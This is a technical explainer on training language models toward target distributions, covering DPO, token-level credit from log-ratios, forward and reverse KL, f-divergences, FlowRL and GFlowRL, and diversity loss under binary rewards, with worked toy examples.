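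Here σ is the logistic function, which converts log odds to a probability. In standard RLHF, developers use this equation to fit the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues instead replaced each reward with β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Both outputs respond to the same prompt, so β log Z is the same for both and cancels in the difference. Developers therefore don't have to compute Z, which would be the hardest part to compute.

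What remains is a probability of preference that depends only on two language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts the model being trained in the place of π* and adjusts it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For a preferred output y_w and a rejected output y_l, the loss is

−log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w)/π₀(y_w)) − β log(π_θ(y_l)/π₀(y_l)))

Suppose raters compare Quito with Rome. Quito's reward is higher by 1, so the raters choose it σ(1) = 73% of the time. Before training, π_θ equals π₀, both log-ratios are zero, and the model predicts that raters will choose Quito 50% of the time. DPO raises the probability of Quito relative to Rome until the prediction reaches 73%. At β = 1, this happens when Quito is 0.91 times as likely as Rome, the same ratio as in π*.

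The DPO update raises the log-probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one. It gives more weight to pairs the model currently ranks the wrong way round. In experiments, a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did better than PPO at controlling the sentiment of generated text, and matched or improved response quality in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

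Replacing the reward in this way doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Two rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same π*. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every such group of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π/π₀). A language model can therefore act as its own reward model if the base model is available for comparison.

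But the data may not determine the whole distribution. If raters only compare Quito with Rome, the loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. A model that suggests Rome 5% of the time, Quito 4.5% and Paris 90.5% fits the comparisons as well as the target does, but it would do badly on the penalised objective, where "Visit Paris" gets no reward. The equivalence between DPO and standard RLHF holds at the optimum with enough comparisons, so it is compatible with Swamy and colleagues' finding that generating and ranking new outputs improved DPO's results.

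### Reading credit from token probabilities

DPO's derivation treats each output as a single action, although the model still generates it token by token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived DPO again in the token-level formulation. The log-ratio for a complete output is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens, and at the optimum each of these satisfies

β log(π*(a | s)/π₀(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V_next − V_now

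Here r(s, a) is any reward for the token itself, and V counts only later rewards, so it is zero once the output is complete. The right-hand side is the token's advantage, computed with soft values. We can find how much credit a token deserves just by comparing its probabilities under the trained and base models.

In the city example at β = 1, "Try" has a log-ratio of +0.54. For the second word, "Oslo" then has −0.45 and "Quito" has +0.55. PPO gets the same kind of information from a critic, but we could read it from the probabilities of a perfectly trained model without fitting a value network.

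Rafailov and colleagues looked for this in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and inserted two errors, a salary of 250,000 instead of 38,000 and a management position instead of an entry-level one. The log-ratios changed mainly at the tokens with the errors, although the training data contained preferences only between whole summaries. This is encouraging, but the evidence is qualitative, and the researchers call for larger studies.

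They also tested whether searching for likely outputs works like searching for high rewards. Adding up the log-ratios shows that the most probable output under π* has the highest value of r + β log π₀, so the search balances reward against probability under the base model. In the city example at β = 1, this output is "Visit Rome", because its higher base probability outweighs Quito's extra point of reward. Keeping five partial summaries at a time instead of one improved win rates against the preferred summaries in the test set by 10–15%, with GPT-4 as the judge. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rates fell, which suggests that the search was exploiting errors in what the model had learned.

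The paper also explains why the probabilities of preferred answers often fall during DPO. The average of log(π_θ/π₀) over outputs from the base model π₀ is −KL(π₀, π_θ), which is negative whenever the two models differ. Developers often first finetune the model on the preferred answers and use the result as π₀, which makes those answers typical outputs of π₀. Their average log-probability therefore has to fall as π_θ moves away from π₀. The gap between preferred and rejected answers can still grow, because the rejected ones fall further. Some of the probability moves to outputs that appear nowhere in the data, which risks overfitting.

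The *Q-function* gives the total future reward from taking a particular action in a particular state and acting optimally afterwards. Rafailov and colleagues' most general result is that a language model's logits are always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. The paper's title refers to this correspondence between rewards r and Q-functions.

This holds for every language model, including an untrained one, so being optimal for some reward does not show that a model has useful goals or good behaviour. For example, the base model is the optimal policy if we reward each output with log π₀(y) and add a bonus for entropy, but that reward only restates the model's own probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the reward for an arbitrary model may not be well behaved. The result is useful because it lets developers calculate token-level credit from a model they have trained on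 a reward they care about.

### Two ways to write the same distribution

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, reach the same equations by starting from generative models. An *autoregressive* model, such as an ordinary language model, gives a probability for each next token. An *energy-based* model gives each complete output a single score and makes the output's probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The tilted distribution is an energy-based model whose score is log π₀(y) + r(y)/β. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) had already compared the two kinds of model and noted that autoregressive models can also be seen as policies with prefixes as states.

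Blondel and colleagues prove that every energy-based model over outputs of limited length corresponds to an autoregressive model with the same probabilities, and vice versa. To convert an energy-based model into an autoregressive one, they add the soft value of everything that could follow a token to that token's immediate score. In the city example at β = 1, "Visit" gets log 0.7 + 0.552 = 0.195 and "Try" gets log 0.3 + 1.453 = 0.249. Exponentiating these scores and normalizing gives "Try" a probability of 0.513, as before. The soft Bellman equation follows from the chain rule of probability, so for text it requires no assumptions about decision-making.

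Even though developers can write down the optimal distribution, they still need to train a model because, according to Blondel and colleagues, sampling from that distribution is usually intractable. Converting next-token scores into whole-output scores takes time proportional to the length of the text, but the reverse takes time that grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and outputs of 20 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences. On their account, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty *distils* the energy-based model into an autoregressive one, which means training the autoregressive model to reproduce the energy-based model's distribution without doing the full conversion.

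The same correspondence applies to supervised learning from examples. If both kinds of model can represent any function, their minimum loss is the same. Blondel and colleagues checked this with tiny synthetic language models, for which they could calculate Z exactly. The energy-based network had access to the whole output, while the autoregressive one had access only to earlier tokens. Their losses converged to the same minimum and stayed close throughout training.

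Under this correspondence, the best next-token probabilities already reflect all the possible continuations, which counts against some researchers' argument that predicting the next token is inherently short-sighted. But a network may not be able to learn these probabilities. It has to compute the value of every possible continuation from the preceding text alone, while an energy-based network only has to score a complete text. Blondel and colleagues leave open how much harder this is, and suggest that writing out reasoning before an answer might help.

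When learning is imperfect, the KL divergence between the autoregressive model and its target is at most 2T times the largest error in any next-token score, where T is the maximum output length in tokens. If no score is off by more than 0.001 and outputs have up to 1,000 tokens, the divergence is at most 2 nats. This is a worst case, since real errors may partly cancel, but small errors can accumulate over a long text.

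Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that a given network may be unable to represent π* exactly. In that case, maximising the penalised objective selects the model with the smallest KL(π_θ, π*), so the direction of the divergence affects which imperfect model training produces.

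## What must the training objective specify if the model is a distribution?

Developers who want a model to follow a particular distribution have to supply more than a reward. They need a target π*, a divergence that measures how far the model is from it, and a way to estimate how the divergence changes with the parameters θ. The estimate is usually the hard part. For any text, developers can compute

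P(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

which is the target probability multiplied by the unknown total Z. But they have no cheap way to generate texts that follow π*.

Pretraining already fits this form. It minimises KL(data, π_θ), so its target is the distribution of human text. Nobody can calculate the true probability of a sentence under that distribution, but the corpus is a huge sample from it, and the gradient can be computed from this sample alone, as the average of −∇log π_θ(y) over the corpus. Finetuning towards π* has the opposite difficulty, because we can score a sentence under π* but have no samples from it.

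### Asking for a proportion

Some wishes concern the whole set of outputs and not any single one. Khalifa and colleagues, who ran the "Paris" experiment described earlier, designed a method for such wishes called Generation with Distributional Control. Developers choose some features of text and the proportion of outputs that should have each one. For example, every text should be about sport, and half should mention a woman. Many distributions satisfy these conditions, and the method picks the one with the smallest KL(p, π₀), which has the form

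π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(λ₁φ₁(y) + … + λₖφₖ(y)) / Z

Here φᵢ(y) is 1 if the text y has feature i and 0 otherwise. The method finds the coefficients λ by sampling many texts from the base model, reweighting each by its exponential factor, and adjusting the λs until the reweighted proportion of texts with each feature matches the requested proportion.

In the city example, suppose we ignore the rater's scores and require only that half the answers begin with "Try". The base model does this 30% of the time. The distribution nearest to the base model that meets this requirement multiplies the probabilities of both "Try" answers by 5/3 and both "Visit" answers by 5/7, which gives Paris 0.286, Rome 0.214, Oslo 0.333 and Quito 0.167. Its KL from the base model is 0.087 nats. Suggesting Paris half the time and Quito the other half would also meet the requirement, but its KL would be 0.916 nats.

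No plain reward can make this distribution the only optimum. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so a mixture of all four answers is optimal only if all four get the same reward, and then every other distribution over them is equally optimal. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak et al., 2022) concludes that reward maximisation can't express constraints on proportions, because a reward scores one text at a time. Its experiments on proportions therefore leave out reward-based methods, including the one with a KL penalty.

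With a KL penalty, though, a reward can produce a chosen proportion, provided someone has worked out the target first. At β = 1, a bonus of 0.847 for "Try" multiplies the odds of "Try" by 7/3, which turns odds of 3 to 7 into even odds and leaves the ratios within each pair unchanged. This bonus is λ, and it depends on the base model. If only one in ten of the base model's answers had begun with "Try", the right bonus would be 2.197.

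### Forward and reverse KL

Pretraining minimises the *forward* KL, KL(π*, π_θ), which averages over outputs sampled from the target, while the penalised objective minimises the *reverse* KL, KL(π_θ, π*), which averages over outputs sampled from the model. If the network can represent the target exactly, both reach zero when the model matches the target. If it can't, which is called *misspecification*, minimising one can produce a very different model from minimising the other.

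Suppose half the good answers to some question have about 40 words and half about 100, with a standard deviation of 10 words around each. The model is too simple to have two peaks, so its answer lengths must follow a single bell curve.

| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Wide curve: mean 70, standard deviation 31.6 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Narrow curve: mean 100, standard deviation 10 | 8.31 | 0.69 |

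The wide curve has the lowest possible forward KL. It covers both peaks, but 47% of its answers have between 50 and 90 words, compared with 16% under the target. A narrow curve over one peak has a lower reverse KL. Nearly all of this model's answers are good, and never writing the short ones adds only log 2, or 0.69 nats, to its reverse KL. The same omission makes the forward KL very large, because half of the target's answers are almost impossible under the model.

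Which error is worse depends on how the model is used. If a 70-word answer is useless because it is too long for a summary and too short for an explanation, the narrow curve is the better model. But if different users need different lengths, the narrow curve gives half of them an answer of the wrong length.

### Learning from the model's own samples

The forward KL seems to need samples from the target, but there is a way round this. Written out, it is

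KL(π*, π_θ) = Σ π*(y) log π*(y) − Σ π*(y) log π_θ(y)

Only the second sum depends on θ, so the gradient is −Σ π*(y) ∇log π_θ(y). Multiplying and dividing each term by π_θ(y) turns the sum into an average over the model's own outputs:

∇KL(π*, π_θ) = −E[(π*(y)/π_θ(y)) ∇log π_θ(y)]

The ratio is an *importance weight*. An output that the target makes twice as likely as the model does counts double.

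We can check this on the request for "Try". At the start, the weights are 5/3 for "Try" answers and 5/7 for "Visit" answers. If a small change raises the log-odds of "Try" by d, the weighted log-probabilities change by 0.3 × 5/3 × 0.7d − 0.7 × 5/7 × 0.3d = 0.2d, which is d times the gap between the desired and current shares, 0.5 − 0.3. The push toward "Try" shrinks as the gap closes and is zero when half the answers begin with "Try", whereas a plain bonus for "Try" would keep raising its share until every answer began with it.

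Developers can compute P but not π*. With a single target, replacing π* with P multiplies the gradient by Z, which changes only the size of the step. With many prompts, each has its own Z, and prompts with a large Z would dominate training. Developers also need Z to measure how close the model is to the target. They can estimate it by averaging P(y)/π_θ(y) over the model's outputs, because the expected value of that ratio is the sum of P(y) over all texts, which is Z. This holds for every θ, so developers can pool estimates from the whole run.

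Long outputs make the weights very noisy, because an output's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios. Suppose each token's ratio is independently 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average weight is then 1 at any length, but the average squared weight is 1.01ⁿ for n tokens, which is 1.1 for 10 tokens, 2.7 for 100 and about 21,000 for 1,000. At 1,000 tokens, a typical weight is below 0.01, and the average comes mostly from a few very large weights. By the usual rule of thumb, 21,000 such samples provide about as much information as one sample from the target.

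Khalifa and colleagues reduce this problem by sampling from a separate copy of the model, which they replace with the current version whenever that version is closer to the target. As the copy approaches the target, the weights approach 1.

"A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation" tested target proportions on a GPT-2 model finetuned on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the model's biographies were about women, and the target was 50%. Training raised the share to about 36% (the paper gives 35.6% in one place and 36.7% in another). A second run set targets for four professions at once: 40% each for science and art, and 10% each for sport and business. Science rose from 1.5% to about 20% and art from about 10% to 31.6%, while sport fell from 19.5% to 11.9% and business from 10.9% to 10.2%. When the targets were women in half the biographies and science in all of them, the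 results were 28.8% and 74.7%.

Every proportion moved in the right direction, but the increases fell well short. The shortfall looks like a failure of inference, since the target distribution is supposed to have the right proportions, but part of it may come from the target itself. The team stopped adjusting the λs once the squared error fell below 0.01, so a target with only one requested proportion could miss it by up to ten percentage points.

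### How close is this to a policy gradient?

The forward KL update has the same form as REINFORCE, with P(y)/π_θ(y) in place of the reward. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues show that the method nevertheless doesn't maximise this "reward". The average of P(y)/π_θ(y) over the model's outputs is Z for every model, so no update can increase it. The reward with a KL penalty also depends on θ, but the extra gradient term this adds is zero. In the forward KL case, the extra term would exactly cancel the rest of the gradient, so the method works only because it leaves that term out.

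But the statistical problem is the same in both cases, so methods for reducing noise carry over. The paper uses the baseline from reinforcement learning, subtracting Z from every weight. In reinforcement learning, the average reward changes as the model improves and needs constant re-estimation, but Z is fixed. For the city request, the weights are divided by Z, so the baseline is 1, and subtracting it gives +0.67 for "Try" and −0.29 for "Visit". Outputs that the model produces too often now have negative weights.

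The baseline made a large difference when each update used few samples. In one task, GPT-2 had to use the word "amazing". With 256 samples per update, the method with the baseline got the word into half of the texts after a million samples, while the method without it never reached half.

*BRAIn* (Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues, 2024) argues that noise is the main reason few developers use distribution matching for human preferences, and that the baseline Z doesn't remove enough of it. The method draws several outputs per prompt and divides each output's importance weight by the sum of the weights for that prompt, so Z cancels. This gives each output a share of the total weight. The method then subtracts the share that the current model would give the same output.

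Suppose the base model produces "Visit Rome" and "Try Quito", and we use the rater's rewards again with β = 1. The target weights are proportional to e¹ and e², which gives shares of 0.27 and 0.73. Subtracting the untrained model's shares of 0.5 each leaves −0.23 for Rome and +0.23 for Quito. The resulting update is a biased estimate of the forward KL gradient, since the full target makes Rome slightly more likely than the base model does. Pandey and colleagues prove that the update is still the correct gradient of a modified divergence, which is zero only when the model equals the target.

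Their method beat DPO on summaries of Reddit posts and on a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. They also prove that one version of DPO, in which the base model writes the outputs and a reward model scores them, is a special case of their method. So noisy estimates caused at least some of the gap between distribution matching and ordinary preference training.

### Other divergences

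The two KL divergences belong to a larger family. To define an *f-divergence*, choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and average f(π_θ(y)/π*(y)) over the target's outputs. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, prove that the gradient is always

E[f′(π_θ(y)/π*(y)) ∇log π_θ(y)]

with the average over the model's own outputs. Every f-divergence therefore has a training method that looks like a policy gradient, with −f′ in the place of the reward. The table compares four of them, setting the credit to zero for an output that already has the right probability. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and Jensen–Shannon compares each distribution with the average of the two.

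| Divergence | Credit if the target makes the output 100 times likelier than the model does | Credit if the target makes it 100 times less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | +99 | −0.99 |
| Reverse KL | +4.6 | −4.6 |
| Jensen–Shannon | +3.9 | −0.68 |
| Total variation | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The forward KL puts a very large weight on outputs that are likely under the target but unlikely under the model. This encourages coverage but makes training depend on a few rare samples. The reverse KL penalizes outputs that are unlikely under the target, and the penalty has no upper limit. If the target gives an output zero probability, as in a ban on swear words, the reverse KL is infinite and developers can't use it.

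Go and colleagues compared the four divergences as training objectives on 13 tasks, mostly with the smallest GPT-2. When they trained for positive sentiment, minimizing the reverse KL produced the most positive texts and the least variety. It also reached by far the lowest reverse KL but didn't reduce the other three divergences, while each of the other objectives reduced all four. Across the tasks, the forward KL tended to give high variety but satisfied the request less well, and Jensen–Shannon was a good compromise between the two goals. The differences persisted as the models grew from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, though all of these models are small by current standards.

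On the tasks that required a particular word, training on the forward KL gave the worst results, even when measured by the forward KL itself. The researchers suspect that the forward KL's noisy weights are the cause. So the divergence that best describes what developers want isn't necessarily the best one to train on.

Misspecification doesn't explain all of this. Go and colleagues also tried targets that the network could represent exactly. Under the reverse KL, variety fell sharply early in training, then recovered as the model spread to the rest of the target. The forward KL still lagged behind. A run that stops early could therefore look collapsed even if the optimum is varied.

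### Trajectory balance

The previous section gave a test for whether a model has reached π*: r(y) − β log(π_θ(y)/π₀(y)) should be the same for every output to a prompt. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, turn this condition into a loss for reasoning models. They take it from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), a family of methods for sampling objects such as molecules in proportion to a reward. In the notation used here, the *trajectory balance* loss for an output is

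[log Z + log(π_θ(y)/π₀(y)) − r(y)/β]²

and it is zero for every output only when π_θ equals π*. A small extra network learns to predict log Z from the prompt.

For the city request at β = 1, log Z is 0.92. Before training, the quantity in brackets is 0.92 for Paris, −0.08 for Rome and Oslo, and −1.08 for Quito. Reducing the squares of these values makes Paris less likely and Quito more likely, and hardly changes the probabilities of Rome and Oslo.

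*FlowRL* changes the loss in several ways to handle answers of up to 8,000 tokens, including standardising the rewards within each group of answers, as GRPO does, and dividing the log-probabilities by the length of the answer. With Qwen2.5-32B, its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 48.4%, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO, though it scored three points lower than PPO on AIME 2024.

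In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) doubted that the network for log Z was learning anything useful in a few hundred training steps. They replaced its output with random numbers, and accuracy didn't fall. They then replaced the network with the average of r/β − log(π_θ/π₀) over the group of answers to each question, and limited how much any one answer could change the model. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, with diversity scored from 1 to 5 by another language model.

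| Method | Average accuracy in mathematics | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.98% | 1.15 |
| GRPO | 32.48% | 1.21 |
| *FlowRL* | 35.63% | 2.64 |
| *FlowRL* with random numbers for log Z | 36.19% | – |
| *GFlowRL* without the limit | 37.02% | – |
| *GFlowRL* | 40.92% | 3.93 |

*GFlowRL* also trained stably on a model with 235 billion parameters, on which *FlowRL* failed to converge. It raised the model's accuracy from 81.29% to 83.35% in 30 training steps, while GRPO reached 82.40% in 100.

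Both papers present this as a move from reward maximisation to distribution matching, but the contrast is weaker than it sounds. For fresh samples from the model, the average gradient of the squared loss with respect to θ is

2E[log(π_θ(y)/π*(y)) ∇log π_θ(y)]

which is twice the gradient of the reverse KL. Zhu and colleagues prove this equivalence themselves, and explain that they chose the reverse KL because they can sample only from the model. The penalised objective of InstructGPT minimises the same divergence to a target of the same form. Any variety that the method preserves must therefore come from the target, which includes many good answers, and not from a divergence that insists on covering them.

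The formula also explains why random numbers did no harm. Anything in the brackets that doesn't depend on the output drops out of the average gradient, so log Z is only a baseline. The group average has the same role in *GFlowRL* as in GRPO. Most of the improvement over *FlowRL* seems to come from the limit on outliers, since accuracy falls by 3.9 points without it.

Dividing by length also changes the target. If the rest of the loss stays the same, the loss is now zero when the log-ratio equals the number of tokens times (r/β − log Z). *FlowRL* uses β = 1/15, so for two answers of 1,000 tokens each, one extra point of standardised reward changes the log-odds by 15,000 instead of 15. Liu, Xu and colleagues call the approximation mild when answers have similar lengths. The target does keep its form in that case, but the optimum gives wrong answers almost no probability. It keeps the base model's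 proportions mainly among answers with equal rewards and similar lengths.

The results are good evidence that a stable method of this kind can beat standard PPO and GRPO set-ups while producing more varied solutions, but weaker evidence for distribution matching as an alternative to reinforcement learning. Testing that would require comparing the method with a policy gradient that has the same target and the same protection against outliers.

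### Does the divergence explain the success?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that the penalised objective works because of the divergence, not the reward. They call this a double dissociation because reward alone fails, while a divergence works without reinforcement learning.

The claim that a divergence works without reinforcement learning is fairly well supported. Pretraining is the obvious example. Generation with Distributional Control is another because it has no reward to maximise, although its update resembles that of REINFORCE. In experiments by Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, it stayed closer to GPT-2 than PPO with a KL penalty did, and its texts were more varied. It satisfies the requested constraints only partly, as the biographies show, but it doesn't degenerate.

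The claim that reward alone fails is harder to defend, because the reasoning models of Cui and colleagues improved without a KL penalty. DAPO and Dr. GRPO, both variants of GRPO, also leave the penalty out. Samineni and colleagues found that removing it from GRPO made little difference to accuracy on school mathematics.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) offers a possible reply. It argues that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to find solutions with a small KL divergence from the original model, even without a KL penalty. If so, the reasoning models do stay near their starting distribution, even though the objective has no term for this.

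The city example shows how this could happen. Suppose we reward every answer that begins with "Try", and training changes only the first word. The model then always says "Try", and Oslo is still twice as likely as Quito. Its KL from the base model is log(1/0.3) = 1.20 nats, the smallest possible for a model that always gets the reward. Supervised finetuning on examples that all say "Try Quito" would lead to the same reward but a KL of 2.30 nats.

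Sampling from the model can't be the whole explanation, though, because REINFORCE also trained GPT-2 on its own samples in the "Paris" experiment, and the model moved very far. Part of the difference may be how rare success was at the start. If a model succeeds with probability p, making it succeed every time requires a KL of at least −log p. This is 1.6 nats for a mathematics question that the model answers correctly one time in five, but 7.6 nats for a word that appears in one text in 2,000. GPT-2 moved even further than this because it repeated the word.

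The two sides also measure success differently. Korbak, Perez and Buckley focus on fluency and diversity, and the falling entropy of the reasoning models partly supports their view. Their critics can point to accuracy, which was lower when Cui and colleagues trained with a KL penalty.

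## What happens to diversity when answers are only right or wrong?

A checker that marks answers only right or wrong gives every correct answer the same reward. A model that always produces the same correct solution to a problem therefore earns as much reward as one that produces many different correct solutions. In practice, RLVR often reduces the number of different solutions a model produces.

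In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The trained models did better with one sample per question, but the base models overtook them when k was large.

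Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, found the same pattern with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Their base model, with 7 billion parameters, proved a theorem 55.3% of the time with one attempt and 86.5% of the time with 256. After training with GRPO, the figures were 70.0% and 81.0%. The base model was already ahead of the trained one when each had 16 attempts.

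A toy example with two questions shows how the curves can cross.

| Model | Success on question A | Success on question B | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 2% | 26.0% | 50.8% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Training has made question A much easier and question B impossible. The average accuracy rises, but extra samples no longer help with question B.

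Pass@k doesn't directly measure variety. A model that always gives the same correct answer to a question has a pass@k of 100% on it. Pass@k falls only when a model no longer produces any correct answer to some questions, for instance because it now uses one approach everywhere and that approach doesn't work on a new problem.

Large values of k can also make the base model look more capable than it is. If the answer to a question is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 23% chance of finding it in 256 tries. Nobody can guess a Lean proof this way, so the Lean results are stronger evidence that the base model could solve the problems.

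Pass@k doesn't always drop. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, trained two models on mathematics with GRPO and tested them on seven benchmarks with 8 to 64 samples per question. The average pass@k of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 55.1% to 51.8%, but that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 65.4% to 67.7%. Qwen still did worse on the hardest questions, dropping almost seven points, or two questions out of 30, on each of two AIME competitions.

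### The filtered model

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the loss of variety to the tie between all the models that are always correct.

One of them, the *filtered model*, stands out if we care about the base model's knowledge. It is the base model conditioned on the answer being correct. It gives each correct answer y the probability π₀(y)/A, where A is the base model's chance of a correct answer, and gives each wrong answer probability zero.

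Suppose the rater in the city example now accepts every answer except "Visit Paris". The base model is then correct 60% of the time, and the filtered model is the restricted model met earlier, which suggests Rome, Oslo and Quito in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1. For any model q that is always correct,

KL(q, π₀) = KL(q, filtered) − log A

so the filtered model is the always-correct model closest to the base model. Its KL from the base model is −log 0.6, or 0.51 nats, compared with 1.20 for always suggesting Rome and 2.30 for always suggesting Quito.

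As β approaches zero, the optimum of the penalised objective approaches the filtered model. Tilting keeps the base model's ratios among answers with equal reward, so with a reward of 1 or 0 it only changes the total share of correct answers. In the city example, that share is 80% at β = 1 and 98.8% at β = 0.25, and it approaches 100% in the limit. Under reward alone, all models that always answer correctly are equally good, but adding even a tiny penalty leaves only one optimum.

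The reverse KL can't be used to train a model directly towards the filtered model. The filtered model gives wrong answers zero probability, so the reverse KL is infinite for any model that can still make a mistake. That includes all standard language models, which give every text some positive probability, so the reverse KL is the same for good and bad models. The forward KL stays finite. For the base model in the city example, it is 0.51 nats.

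Dymetman also shows that a small β can favour a poor approximation of the filtered model. He compares two candidates in a problem with five possible answers, three of them correct. The first candidate is correct 93% of the time and divides its correct answers exactly as the filtered model does. The second is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one answer. Their KL divergences from the base model are 0.44 and 1.22 nats. The penalised objective subtracts β times the KL divergence from accuracy, so the second candidate's 5-point lead in accuracy outweighs its extra 0.78 nats, and it scores higher, whenever β is below about 0.064. This comparison matters only when a model can't match the filtered model exactly, because the filtered model scores higher than both candidates at any small β.

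### What rate of correct answers does β ask for?

The value of β is hard to interpret by itself, and Dymetman suggests thinking about the rate of correct answers in the target instead. Tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). If the base rate is A and we want a rate of μ, then

1/β = log[μ/(1 − μ)] − log[A/(1 − A)]

Suppose we want 90% correct answers, which means odds of 9 to 1. From a base rate of 10%, where the odds are 1 to 9, training has to multiply the odds by 81. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so β is 1/4.39, or 0.228. From a base rate of 50%, training only has to multiply the odds by 9, and β is 0.455. From a base rate of 90%, training doesn't have to change the odds, so β is infinite.

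Developers normally set one β for a whole training set, whose questions can vary widely in difficulty. At β = 0.228, the target is correct 45% of the time on a question with a base rate of 1%, 90% of the time on one with 10%, and 98.8% of the time on one with 50%. A single setting therefore leaves many errors on hard questions and very few on easy ones. A developer could choose a separate β for each question, but would first have to estimate its base rate, which takes many samples if the rate is very low.

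### When the model can't represent the target

For the filtered model, the earlier formula for next-token probabilities reduces to

π₀(a | s) × (chance of success after adding a) / (chance of success before)

where both chances assume that the base model finishes the answer. In the city example, the base model succeeds 60% of the time from the prompt and always succeeds after "Try", so the filtered model starts with "Try" with a probability of 0.3 × 1/0.6 = 0.5. For a difficult theorem, the network would need to know after every token how likely the base model is to complete the proof. Always writing out one known proof is much easier, because the network only has to learn a single next token for each prefix along the way.

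Dymetman built a very small example of this problem. The outputs are the 27 possible sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The base model is correct about 35% of the time. The model in training is misspecified because its last token depends only on the middle one, so it can't use the first token to produce a match. Dymetman started from the closest available copy of the base model and maximised the penalised objective with exact gradients, which removes sampling noise.

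| 1/β | Entropy in nats | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%) |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats and spreads its probability over all nine correct sequences. At 1/β = 5, the trained model puts 97% of its probability on three of them, and at 1/β = 10 it puts 97% on one. Entropy also collapsed in repeat tests with eight random base models.

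The model drops most of the correct sequences because it is misspecified. For its output to be correct every time, the middle token must determine the first, so each middle token can appear in only one of the sequences the model generates. Such a model can generate at most three correct sequences without ever making a mistake.

But misspecification doesn't explain the last step, from three sequences to one. A model that starts with any token and then repeats it produces 000, 111 and 222, and is always correct. If it keeps the base model's ratios among the three, it is closer to the base model than one that always writes 000, so it scores higher on the penalised objective at every β. Gradient ascent must have settled on a suboptimal solution.

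A related result from Dymetman supports this reading. When he let the last token depend on both earlier ones, the model could represent the filtered model exactly, yet training from the base model still led to collapse when β was small. He suggests that the strong early push towards correct answers moves the model to a concentrated solution before it gets near the target. Starting instead from a model trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. So the outcome can depend on the path training takes, even when the model can represent the target.

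The alternatives in this example also have drawbacks. Among models that can't see the first token, the one with the lowest forward KL from the filtered model covers the correct sequences much better. But it is right only about 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model. A developer with no way to check answers might well prefer the collapsed model.

This is a toy example by a single author, who describes his broader argument about collapse as a qualitative prediction without a formal guarantee. A network with billions of parameters is far more flexible than a model that looks back one token. The example shows that collapse can happen with a perfectly varied target and no sampling noise, but not how often misspecification causes it in practice.

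### Between forward and reverse KL

Kruszewski and colleagues trained towards the filtered model directly. Dymetman is one of the paper's four authors, so its results aren't independent support for his analysis. The team used *α-divergences*, a family of measures that runs from the forward KL to the reverse KL. For a model π and a target p, the divergence is

D(π, p) = [1 − Σ π(y)^α p(y)^(1−α)] / [α(1 − α)]

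for α between 0 and 1. It approaches the forward KL as α approaches 0 and the reverse KL as α approaches 1. A wrong answer has p(y) = 0, so it adds nothing to the sum, and the divergence stays finite for every α below 1.

The training method, α-DPG, samples answers from the current model and gives each one a credit of

(p(y)/π_θ(y))^(1−α) − 1

The table shows this credit for three kinds of answer. A correct answer is "too rare" if the model gives it a hundredth of the probability that the filtered model does, and "too common" if the model gives it a hundred times that probability.

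| α | Correct but too rare | Correct but too common | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +99 | −0.99 | −1 |
| 0.25 | +30.6 | −0.97 | −1 |
| 0.5 | +9 | −0.90 | −1 |
| 0.9 | +0.58 | −0.37 | −1 |
| 0.999 | +0.005 | −0.005 | −1 |

When α is close to 1, all correct answers get almost the same credit and wrong ones get 1 less, which is REINFORCE with a constant subtracted from the reward. When α is close to 0, a correct answer that the model produces too often gets nearly the same negative credit as a wrong answer. This protects variety but makes accuracy rise more slowly. The very large credits for rare answers made training unstable, so the team capped them at 10.

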